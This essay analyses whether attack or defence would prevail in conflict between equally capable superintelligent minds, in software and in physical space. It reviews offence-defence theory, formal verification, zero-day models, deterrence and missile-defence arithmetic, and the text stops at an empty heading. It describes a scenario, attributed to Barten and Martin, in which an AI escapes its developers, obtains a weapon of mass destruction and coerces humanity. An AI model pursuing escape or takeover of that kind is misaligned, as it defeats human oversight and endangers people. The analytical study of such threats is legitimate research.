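# Offence and defence between superintelligent minds, in physical space and in software

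## The question and the background it needs

The offence-defence balance measures how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given the technology and the setting. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain wars between states. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to superintelligent minds, which would most likely be AIs and would far exceed any human at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and engineering. If two such minds fought, would the attacker or the defender have the advantage?

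The question concerns two superintelligent minds of equal ability. Each has factories, weapons and computers, and one wants the metal in the other's planets, the light of its star and the machines it thinks with. Equal ability matters because a much cleverer mind would presumably win whether attack or defence had the advantage. It also helps to assume that both minds have reached technological maturity, meaning that they have found nearly every technology that physics allows. Neither then has a weapon that the other has yet to invent, so the outcome depends on physics, mathematics, resources and the distance between them.

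In physical conflict, the attacker uses matter and energy, including weapons, machines, organisms, explosions and beams. In software conflict, it only sends data to the opponent's computers or reads data from them. One line of argument leads to opposite answers for the two.

### The argument in its simplest form

Any object holds together because its parts attract one another with finite strength, so enough energy will break it, wherever it is. A thicker wall raises the energy needed but never makes it infinite. The attacker also picks the time and place, while the defender has to guard everything it wants to keep. So the attacker may win in physical space.

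Defence may win in software if an attacker can reach a computer only by sending it data. The program determines what the computer does with each message. A superintelligent attacker would be extremely good at finding flaws in the program, but if no message can make the program do something its owner forbade, the attack will fail.

Both conclusions are tentative. In the physical case, being able to destroy something doesn't mean being able to capture it, and an attacker who wants a working computer the size of a moon gains little by vaporising it. The software conclusion depends on the program having no exploitable flaws and the chips executing it as written.

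### Who has put it forward

Both halves appear in *Gaming the Future* (2024), Duettmann's revision of a book she wrote with Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller. All three work with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports advanced technologies. The chapter on digital defence, *Uphold Voluntarism*, opens with the contrast. They write that no physical wall is impenetrable, since some stronger force can always break through, whereas in software "perfect boundaries are cheap and plentiful". These boundaries are the hardware that keeps one program out of another's memory, the rules that stop one piece of code from tampering with another, and encryption. They add that a network can carry only bits and no violence, as long as one ignores its ties to the physical world.

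The chapter also notes that a physical attacker must spend resources on each victim. Malicious software, once it works, can spread to billions of machines with almost no further resources from the attacker, because it runs on the victims' own. With today's flawed software, a digital attack therefore often takes fewer resources than a physical one. This is compatible with the claim about perfect boundaries, because the digital attack depends on flaws. A flaw that every machine shares exposes all of them at once, while a program without flaws gives the attacker nothing to exploit. The chapter attributes today's insecurity to the holes that programmers cut in the boundaries so that programs can work together, and suggests that better design could make those holes safe.

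Miller has made the software claim more strongly elsewhere. According to the summary of his talk in *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, he cited seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of its security, to argue that rigorous engineering can give defenders "an absolute advantage over attackers". An absolute advantage is one that no spending can overcome, and a record of no known flaws is not enough to establish it. *Uphold Voluntarism* more cautiously says that engineers may well build a perfect system but can never be certain that they have, because the proof checker may contain a bug or people may misunderstand what the proof means.

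The original version of Foresight Institute's chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* is mainly concerned with a trend it calls "small kills all", in which fewer and fewer people can cause ever greater harm. Building a nuclear weapon takes a large project and special materials, but DNA synthesis could become cheap enough for people to print deadly proteins or cells at home, and machines that build with atomic precision could turn ordinary materials into new kinds of weapon.

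Their remedy is an "active shield", a network of sensors and defensive machines, deployed in advance, that detects and counters attacks much as white blood cells do. Such a network could itself become a tool of conquest, so they want many parties to own pieces of it and watch one another. If one piece turns rogue, the rest can overpower it. This defence relies on a majority, so it does not carry over to a duel between two equal minds, where there is no third party to help outnumber the aggressor. They do not hold that attack must win in physical space. Their view is closer to saying that no barrier will hold by itself, but that many defenders who distrust one another might hold off an attack.

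Miller discussed these ideas in a four-hour conversation in 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the decision theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Peterson moderated. The topics listed in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* cover both software and physical space, including seL4, cryptographic separation, molecular engineering, nuclear arms control and Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The two men share long-term goals but disagree about strategy. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning the building of superintelligence. Miller replies that such a pause would make a singleton, a single agent that holds power over everything, more likely, and he regards that as the greatest danger. He would rather divide power among many.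 That plan depends heavily on defence, since parties can keep one another in check only if each can survive an attack, alone or with allies.

A less polished exchange shows how the two halves of the question are connected. In 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking into several computing systems, and readers argued about the debate in the comments under *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter took up Hotz's remarks on software that has a formal proof, which is a machine-checked demonstration that a program does what its specification says. The commenter argued that if a program is secured against every class of error its language permits, nobody can break it by technical means, however intelligent they are. The commenter suggested that AIs could translate existing software module by module into a formal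 definition, humans would review the result, and a captive superintelligence with full access to the source code would then try to break in.

Another commenter asked whether a superintelligence that could not break into the software would choose a physical attack instead. The first commenter agreed that it would, and said the contest would then be between weapons wielded by robots on each side. Others objected that the software might not stay secure, because real hardware never matches the abstraction that a proof describes and writing an exact specification is extremely hard.

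These are forum comments and carry no special authority, but their reasoning about switching routes is sound. Suppose an attacker needs a million units of effort to break into a mind's computers by sending them data, and a thousand to smash them with projectiles. A perfect proof that the software is secure makes the first attack impossible, but the attacker still needs only a thousand units to smash the computers. If both halves of the argument are true, the defender's victory in software settles only the contests in which the attacker cannot reach the hardware or wants something that force would destroy.

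Hotz doubts that anyone would write flawless software. A day after the debate he wrote that a programmer with no bugs is working too slowly and will lose in a competitive environment, although he also assumes that a superintelligence could not crack the keys of AES, a standard cipher. His point about speed is strongest during a race, and weaker for two technologically mature minds that have had millennia to be thorough.

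### The balance and the security dilemma

Current arguments about AI policy use the same vocabulary. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* gives several examples, including Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration", a defence-first programme for AI, and the remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that biology has an asymmetry between attack and defence. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, define the balance as one between hostile AI capable of taking over the world and equally powerful AI that does what its operators intend. They suggest that humanity may need to rely less on a globally agreed pause if the defending AI can win decisively in the domains that matter. Their definition gives each AI a fixed role, whereas in the duel considered here either mind may attack, and each must plan for both attack and defence.

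The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. One state arms for its own safety, and its neighbours arm too because they cannot be sure of its intentions. Everyone may end up less safe although nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He called the world doubly dangerous when attack has the advantage and preparations look alike, because even a state content with what it has is then under pressure to behave aggressively. The world is doubly safe when defence has the advantage and preparations look different, since a state can then protect itself without alarming anyone.

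The two halves of the argument, software and physical space, fall near opposite corners of this scheme. Repairing the flaws in its own software does not give a mind a way into anyone else's. But if a mind builds a fleet of fast, heavily powered spacecraft, it may be preparing to trade or to bombard, and its neighbour cannot easily tell which. The separation is imperfect, though, because a mind that is safe from counter-attack is freer to be aggressive.

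Offensive realists, who hold that states always seek more power, reject the idea of an offence-defence balance. They argue that attackers and defenders can use most weapons alike, so the balance is too vague to explain much. Charles Glaser answers that a weapon's label is irrelevant and that its net effect is the difference between how attackers fare when both sides have it and how they fare when neither does. This is the sense that matters for superintelligent minds, because their machines may be unlike any human weapon.

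Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that if attack beat defence, nations would constantly start wars, aggressors would wipe out their victims, and any army kept at home would be wasted. The real world does not look like that, and the essay draws the hopeful conclusion that defence will continue to dominate once digital minds arrive. The inference is shaky because peace can also rest on the fear of retaliation, when each side can destroy the other and neither can prevent it.

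Miller and his co-authors concede in the Foresight Institute chapter that if one power could deploy an active shield before its rivals, the rivals might attack first out of fear, even though the shield is defensive. They admit they have no simple answer.

### Why the answer matters

The balance between offence and defence affects how many superintelligent minds could coexist and whether an early lead lasts. If attack wins everywhere, each mind is safe only while its rivals are weak, deterred or dead, and the likely end is a single survivor or a truce that rests on threats. If defence wins, a mind with a small territory can hold out against a larger one, and many could coexist. Miller and his co-authors hope for a world that nobody can take over, because enough capable forces would resist. But strong defence also protects early claims. A mind that claimed a thousand stars a century before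 anyone else would keep them, fairly or not. Duettmann names a "winner-takes-all arms race to expand first" as one possible outcome for civilisation, and easy defence would encourage such a race, since latecomers could never take territory that others had already claimed.

### Whether such minds would fight at all

All of this assumes a fight, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to avoid fighting one another by making binding deals. The test case in his debate with Hotz was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. MIRI researchers have shown that certain simple programs can cooperate in this game by reading each other's source code and proving facts about it. Hotz is 99 per cent sure that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could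 not do the same, and he adds that source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. To get around this, commenters under the *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* post proposed that each mind send a simple negotiating program into a closed arena that reveals only the verdict, so that neither exposes its own code. One commenter also suggested checking the other side's hardware by sending a program that takes ten seconds on the genuine chip and twenty on the fastest known simulation, then timing the answer. Hotz's defenders kept asking what would make either side respect the verdict once it could gain by ignoring it, and the thread never settled that question.

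The dispute can stay open here, because a bargain also depends on what each side could win by force. Suppose two minds contest resources worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and each would win half the time. Each then expects 40 from war (half of 100, less 10), and any split that leaves both with at least 40 beats fighting. If attack has the advantage, and whoever strikes first wins nine times in ten, each mind expects 80 from striking first, and no division of 100 gives 80 to both. Only a promise that neither could break would then keep the peace, and Yudkowsky and Hotz disagree about whether such promises are possible. If defence has the advantage, and a first strike succeeds one time in ten, the attacker's expected gain of 10 only offsets the 10 lost by fighting, so neither mind has a reason to attack and they hardly need the promise.

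## How an advantage is measured, and when it would be absolute

Most scholars measure the offence-defence balance by comparing what an attack costs with what the defender spent to stop it. A first strike that wins nine times in ten is clearly an advantage, but that success rate doesn't account for either amount.

### The cost ratio

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend 3 billion dollars to overcome a defence that cost 1 billion, the ratio is 3 and defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when the ratio is below 1. The same ratio can be applied to destroying a computer or stealing data, and two superintelligent minds could measure costs in joules or tonnes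 of metal instead of dollars.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones had proposed a similar ratio in 1995. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that his version treats the ratio as constant, so if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million must offset $2 million. If the ratio never changes, a rich enough attacker always wins and no defence can have an absolute advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, so it can change as the defender spends more.

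Both older definitions also assume that an attack either succeeds or fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, which takes the attacker's and defender's budgets and gives the degree of success the attacker can expect. Success might be measured as a probability, an area of land or a number of stolen secrets. An analyst can fix the degree of success and find the smallest attacking budget that reaches it, or fix both budgets and find how well the attacker does. A mind would want the first figure when planning its defences and the second when deciding whether to attack with what it already has.

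Real costs are hard to establish. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by six orders of magnitude, which is too much to calculate a useful ratio. Two technologically mature minds are an easier case in one respect, because physics sets a minimum for some of the resources they would need, such as the energy to accelerate a projectile.

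### Taking territory and striking first

In his 1978 account of the security dilemma, Jervis said attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack.

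The first question matters most for arms races. Suppose a state can offset every 100 its rival spends on attacking forces by spending 50. One side spends 100, its rival responds with 50, the first side responds with 25, and the race peters out after the two have spent 200 in total. If offsetting 100 costs 120, each response is larger than the last (100, 120, 144 and so on), and the race stops only when one side runs out of money, the two make a deal, or one starts a war.

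First-strike advantage matters in a crisis. It often accompanies a cost advantage for the attacker, but it can exist without one. Suppose two minds have identical fleets, built at the same price, whose ships are helpless in dock and almost impossible to hit once they are under way. Neither has a cost advantage, but whichever fires first destroys the other's fleet. Since both know this, a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted. Glaser and Kaufmann therefore treat first-strike advantage as a separate quantity, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. The two problems also have different remedies. Keeping the ships out of dock would remove the temptation to strike first, but it wouldn't help a defender whose weapons cost three times as much as the attacks they stop.

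### Time

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure the contest in time. Their draft paper *The Polarity Problem* asks whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several. In its simplest model, one AI leads and another lags. The outcome depends on how long the leader takes to prepare and carry out an attack, how long the laggard takes to prepare a defence, and how far behind the laggard is in time. Computing power, materials and intelligence affect the outcome only by changing these times.

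The leader wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. If an attack takes ten days and a defence takes six, a lag of three days means the defence is ready on day nine and holds, while a lag of five means it is ready on day eleven, a day too late. The time an AI needs to become capable makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both sides.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might be 92 per cent confident that either the lag alone or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. The leader wins in all those cases, so its chance of victory is at least 92 per cent, and it could be higher because the two delays together may exceed the attack time even when neither does alone. But if the lag averages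 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the leader's chance of victory is only about 0.3 per cent.

When either AI can attack, the laggard's attack succeeds only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. This condition is much harder to meet, and the leader may strike while the laggard is still preparing. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind therefore has more reason to defend.

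For minds of equal ability that started together, the lag is zero and attack wins if it takes less time to prepare than the defence against it. But the model assumes that a completed defence stops every later attack, so two minds that have had millennia to prepare would both be safe. That assumption comes from cybersecurity, where a thorough repair can have roughly this effect. It fits physical conflict badly, because a fleet can return with better weapons and no wall can stop every later attack. Lag could still matter there as the time a defender takes to notice that an attack is coming.

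### What the defender is trying to keep

A defender may want to survive, to keep its resources, or to avoid any damage at all, and the balance between offence and defence can differ for each goal. Suppose a mind runs copies of itself at a hundred sites, and an attacker strikes them all, with an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. The mind will lose about ninety sites, and with them most of its resources, and it has almost no chance of avoiding damage altogether. But the chance that every copy is destroyed is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000, so the mind will almost certainly survive.

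This result depends on the strikes being independent. If the copies share a flaw that lets one attack kill them all, a hundred copies are no better than one.

The attacker's goal matters in the same way. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1*, a post on the blog The Course Correct, gives the example of an imaginary mountainous country with a small population. An invader who wants half the territory must spend three times as much as the defender. An invader who wants all of it only has to match the defender's spending, because the defender has too few people to hold the whole territory. A modest improvement in the defence of one half could even lead the invader to try to take the whole country.

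A defender can also lose something without the attacker gaining it. If a mind wrecks its own factories as the enemy arrives, the enemy gets nothing, but the factories are gone. This counts as a successful defence if the purpose was to make invading pointless, but not if it was to keep the factories.

### Denial and punishment

A defender can stop an attack by denial, which means making it fail, or by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate so heavily that the attack isn't worth making. A shield that intercepts missiles works by denial, while a submarine that will fire back after its country's cities are destroyed works by punishment. The submarine protects the cities only as long as the enemy believes it will fire and cares about the damage it would do.

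Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models that include each AI's preferences make it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose an attacker values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of victory is above 20 per cent. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to minus 500, the chance must be above 93 per cent. If failure leaves the attacker no worse off than peace, any chance of victory is enough. The threat of retaliation deters the attacker in this example only because the attack might fail. An attacker certain of destroying its victim and everything the victim would use to strike back has no retaliation to fear.

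So punishment requires some denial. The defender can leave its cities exposed, but it has to protect a retaliatory force. It must also be able to tell who attacked, and its retaliation must seriously harm the attacker. A mind with backups in many places might be hard to punish, because it could lose most of what it owns and carry on.

Jervis thought that a world kept peaceful by the threat of retaliation is, for many purposes, defence-dominant. Nuclear weapons cannot take territory from a rival who can retaliate, so states behave much as they would if defence had the advantage. That view is reasonable for predicting how often wars break out. By the cost ratio, though, such a world is offence-dominant, because each side can still destroy the other cheaply. This matters when a threat fails to deter, whether because of an accident, an attacker who cannot be traced or a mind that is willing to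 die. A defence that can block the attack (denial) still works in those cases, but one that relies on retaliation (punishment) leaves both sides ruined. The rest of the argument about superintelligent minds is easier to follow if "defence has the advantage" refers only to denial.

Keeping the peace by threats can also be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy arms and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely, but wars tend to be small, quick and less damaging, and the states are somewhat better off than when attack has a moderate advantage. That last result is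 probably not very reassuring for two superintelligent minds, since even a quick war may destroy the loser.

### Grades of advantage

How far denial can go depends on how the budget needed for a successful attack grows with the defender's budget, D. The table gives the smallest attack budget that succeeds with some agreed probability under each of four simple rules.

| Attack budget needed | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | Grade of the defender's advantage |
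|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | Relative |
| D² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Relative, growing with scale |
| 2 to the power D | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ | Practically absolute once D is large enough |
| No finite budget | none | none | none | Strictly absolute |

Under the first rule (in general kD, where k is the cost ratio), the attacker must double its spending whenever the defender does. The ratio stays at 3, so an attacker with more than three times the defender's wealth wins. Under the second rule, the attacker must quadruple its spending each time the defender doubles. A large defender is therefore much safer than a small one when each faces an enemy of its own size, though a very rich attacker can still win.

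Exponential growth can make an advantage practically absolute. Suppose that overcoming D units of defence takes 2ᴰ units of attack, and that each unit of attack uses at least one atom. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 2ᴰ passes that number when D is about 266, so no attacker could assemble enough to overcome a defender with 266 units. The advantage still wouldn't be strictly absolute, because that would require a law of nature that ruled out success with any amount of resources.

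Attack, too, would have an absolute advantage if some fixed amount of resources within the attacker's reach, say 500 units, could beat every possible defence, however large. Milder cases, such as an attack that needs only the square root of D, lie between this and the first row of the table.

Two conditions apply to all these grades. First, an attack counts as beating the defence only if it succeeds with at least the agreed probability. An attacker who guesses a password at random has a tiny chance of success with almost no effort, so if any chance above zero counted, hardly any advantage would be absolute. Second, the attacker's budget must be the smallest that works by any route. If breaking the software takes a budget of 2 to the power D, but smashing the computers takes 3D and would serve the attacker just as well, the defender's advantage is only relative.

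### How the balance changes with scale

If both sides keep growing, an advantage may shift from one to the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. Their first example is an invasion. The defender spreads its army evenly along a front because it cannot tell where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs superior numbers wherever it tries to break through. But only so many troops can fight effectively in one place.

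In their illustration, the front has ten points, an attacker needs a two-to-one superiority to break through, and each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point. If both armies have one unit, the attacker puts everything at a single point, where the defender has 0.1 of a unit. Overcoming that takes 0.2 of a unit, and the other 0.8 gets through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through, and with four, 0.8 does. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker can bring no more than one unit against it, and nobody gets through.

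Once the defender has five units, no attacking army, however large, can break through, because only one unit fits at each point. Within the model, this crowding gives the defender an absolute advantage. The advantage would disappear if the attacker could fly over the front or pack more force into the same space.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern. Attacks on a fully defended point must fail. The defender must be able to defend every point fully with enough resources. With fewer resources, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and fail otherwise.

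Missile defence probably breaks the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average and a thousand produce a hundred, even though the two sides' budgets stay in the same proportion. To keep the average down to one hit, the ship needs one interceptor per missile against ten missiles, three against a thousand and six against a million. Larger budgets on both sides therefore favour the attacker, though the advantage grows slowly. The ship might in principle surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think swarms of defensive drones have a better chance, because drones can hover, coordinate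 closely and take on several attackers in turn.

This also affects the time model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defences will take longer to prepare than attacks, partly because attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when budgets are small. Two mature minds would have enormous budgets, so if Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern holds for software, that reason would not apply to them.

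### A program with twenty flaws

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a particular flaw only if it has found the flaw and the defender has missed it, which has probability p(1−p). The attacker needs only one such flaw, so its chance of getting in is 1−(1−p(1−p))²⁰.

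| Chance p that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 5 | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 2% |

When neither side searches well, the attacker usually finds nothing. As both improve, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed, because two random searches seldom turn up the same few flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla similarly argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have rediscovered any particular flaw that a defender finds, so hunting for flaws does little to keep attackers out. His argument holds near the top of the table, but near the bottom the defender has found almost every flaw, which leaves an equally diligent attacker little to use.

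Once the defender is that thorough, extra effort hardly helps the attacker. If the defender finds 99 per cent of flaws, an attacker who goes on to find all of them raises its chance of getting in only from 18.0 to 18.2 per cent. If the defender finds every flaw, the chance is zero however much effort the attacker makes.

This is as close as the example comes to an absolute advantage, and it rests on several assumptions. The most important is that the program has a fixed stock of flaws and that repairs add no new ones, which is doubtful for real software. The result also depends on the number of flaws. If there are 2,000, a defender who finds 99.9 per cent of them still leaves the attacker an 86 per cent chance. To bring that back to 2 per cent, the defender could miss only about one flaw in 100,000.

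The attacker does better when the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools and find the same flaws, the defender repairs exactly those the attacker would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, and the flaws found by two superintelligent minds of equal ability might overlap a great deal.

The example also compares the two searches only after both have finished. In a real contest, an attacker could find a flaw and use it before the defender finds it. A defender can avoid this by finishing its search before it connects the program to anything, if nobody forces it to hurry.

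The last few flaws are probably harder to find than the first, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that each unit of effort finds the same number until none remain. If each unit instead halves the number still hidden, the defender needs about ten units to find 99.9 per cent of them and never quite reaches 100. Each further unit then roughly halves the attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker's budget is unlimited, so the defender's advantage becomes enormous but never strictly absolute.

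### Whether there is a single balance

One objection to all these measures is that there is no offence-defence balance to measure. The result of an attack depends on the weapons, the terrain, the goal and the skill of the people fighting, so a single number for an entire era averages over cases that have little in common. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that attack has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defence does. He notes that the balance can refer to stability, expense, damage, coercion or even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He concludes that a single definition is "probably not feasible or even desirable".

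The Course Correct adds that the balance between two countries can depend on which of them attacks. In its example, Countryland would have to spend three times what Nationplace spends on defence to invade it, a ratio of 3. Nationplace, which has put all its effort into offensive weapons, could invade Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland spends on defence, a ratio of 1/6. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get 1/2, which it calls the compound balance, a term it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. Because this is below 1, the balance favours attack overall, even though invading Nationplace would be very expensive.

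A third country makes an advantage harder to measure. Countryland builds impenetrable walls against its neighbours, which protect it from Nationplace's army. But its other neighbour, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious germs, and had held back only because it feared the disease would spread home. Now the walls would contain the disease, so Stateground no longer has that reason to hold back. A purely defensive measure has made one attack harder and another easier, and anyone who looked only at the border with Nationplace would miss the increased danger from Stateground.

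These examples seriously weaken the idea that a technology, or a century, has one balance, but they don't rule out a balance for a specified contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that it is often better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Each figure in The Course Correct's example is a balance of this kind, and the essay needs those figures to make its point.

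A specification for two superintelligent minds would have to include the attacker's goal, the routes open to it, the distance between the two minds, their budgets and how long each has had to prepare. Some of the usual complications don't arise. The minds are equally skilled by assumption, and if they also own the same things in similar places, the ratio is the same whichever of them attacks. The compound balance is then that ratio squared. A ratio of 3 becomes 9 and a ratio of 1/3 becomes 1/9, so squaring never changes whether offence or defence has the advantage. The goal and the distance still matter, because a defence that holds against conquest from another star may be useless against a bomb set off nearby.

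## Why attack may win in physical space at short range

Two minds that share a planet, or the space just above it, can reach each other within minutes. The argument that attack wins at this range has four premises. Releasing energy at a point is easier than building something that withstands it. The attacker chooses its target, while the defender has to cover everything it values. A short distance leaves the defender little warning. And the attacker may need only one success in one kind of warfare, because even a perfect missile shield does not stop a plague.

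### Energy against armour

An attacker can use nuclear energy, but all known armour relies on chemical bonds, which hold every solid object together and are much weaker than the forces inside an atomic nucleus. Vaporising a kilogram of carbon takes about 60 million joules, which is near the top of the range for any material. A kilogram of uranium releases about 80 trillion joules if all of it undergoes fission, enough to vaporise about 1,300 tonnes of carbon. Better engineering doesn't remove this difference, so two technologically mature minds would probably still face it.

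A projectile can destroy its target without explosives if it moves fast enough. A one-kilogram object moving at 10 kilometres per second, a common speed for collisions between satellites, has 50 million joules of kinetic energy, about twelve times the energy in a kilogram of TNT.

Rock helps the defender more than armour does. An explosion spreads its energy in all directions, so the distance at which it destroys things grows only with roughly the cube root of its power. A bomb must be about a thousand times as powerful to reach ten times as deep, while a shaft ten times as deep costs far less than a thousand times as much, at least for the first few kilometres. The attacker can send several bombs down the same hole, but a deeply buried computer is still much harder to destroy than you would expect from the energy figures.

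The mind also needs power and a way to shed heat, which usually means equipment on the surface. An attacker who destroys its solar collectors, launch sites and antennas may leave it alive but helpless.

### Many targets and many kinds of attack

Barten and Martin call the defender's need to cover every weak point the "many-to-one" problem. The usual remedy is to use several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. If five independent layers each stop 60 per cent of attacks, about 1 per cent get through all five (0.4⁵).

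Layers help only against an attack that has to pass through all of them. Barten and Martin therefore add what they call the single domain theorem, under which the entire defence fails if attack beats defence in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. If a defender has a 90 per cent chance of holding out in each of five separate domains, and the attacker tries all five, the chance of holding out everywhere is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 per cent.

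The theorem is true almost by definition, because "sufficient" already implies the conclusion. Whether it applies to a particular opponent depends on whether success in any single domain would be sufficient against that opponent. In Barten and Martin's example, an AI escapes from its developers, persuades someone to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. Humanity is vulnerable to such threats because people all need air, food and one another. The premise that one success is sufficient is much weaker for a mind that runs on different kinds of machine in many places, because it has no single body to threaten.

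Barten and Martin also point out that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could steal, hack and bribe. This difference handicaps a security company or a police force, but it would not exist between two minds that answer to nobody.

### Stopping a hundred warheads

Missile defence is a good test of these premises because engineers have worked on it for decades. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over 65 years, mostly to stop intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

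A defence against intercontinental missiles has three opportunities to intercept. It can hit the missile while the rocket is burning, which lasts three to five minutes. It can hit the warhead as it coasts through space, which takes twenty to thirty minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the United States. Or it can hit the warhead after it re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute before impact.

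Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads, and each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. If the defender fires n interceptors at each warhead, a given warhead gets through with probability 0.4ⁿ, and the chance of stopping all 100 is (1 − 0.4ⁿ)¹⁰⁰.

| Interceptors per warhead | Chance that a given warhead gets through | Chance of stopping all 100 |
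|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | practically zero |
| 2 | 16% | about 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | 2.6% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 36% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 99% |

A defender who wants 99 per cent confidence therefore needs about 1,000 interceptors for 100 warheads. The 60 per cent figure is realistic for slower missiles, which are easier to stop. According to the American Physical Society, Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range missiles in one attack on air bases in Israel. Those missiles flew at about 3 kilometres per second, while ICBM warheads travel at more than 7.

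The many-targets premise supports attack less strongly here than one might expect. As with the warship, the number of interceptors needed per target grows slowly, from 10 against 100 warheads to about 13 against 1,000. The defender can also save most of its interceptors by firing one at each warhead, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. With the same limit of ten shots per warhead, this takes an average of about 1.7 interceptors per warhead, or roughly 170 instead of 1,000 against 100 warheads. But the defender needs time for up to ten rounds. At short range it may have time for only one or two, and the lack of warning would then force it to use many more interceptors.

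The most doubtful assumption is that interceptors fail independently. The American Physical Society notes that extra interceptors don't help if they all fail because of one design flaw or because none can tell a warhead from a decoy. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a shared failure that makes every interceptor miss, the defender's chance of success can't exceed 98 per cent, however many interceptors it fires.

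Decoys for use in space can be light and cheap to make because there is no air to slow them, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. If each of the 100 warheads travels with ten convincing balloons, the defender has 1,100 objects to shoot at and needs 11,000 interceptors for the same confidence. The attacker can also blind the defender's radars with a nuclear explosion. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and many radars would have difficulty tracking anything inside or behind it.

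The American Physical Society considered only the ICBMs that North Korea might have within 15 years, leaving out the larger and more sophisticated forces of Russia and China. It judged that the capabilities of American defences are low even against that limited threat, and will probably still be low at the end of those 15 years.

That verdict assumes that the defender is protecting cities. A single warhead could kill a million people, so the defence must be nearly perfect to be decisive. A mind with copies at many sites only has to survive, so it could let far more warheads through.

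### The price of one more missile

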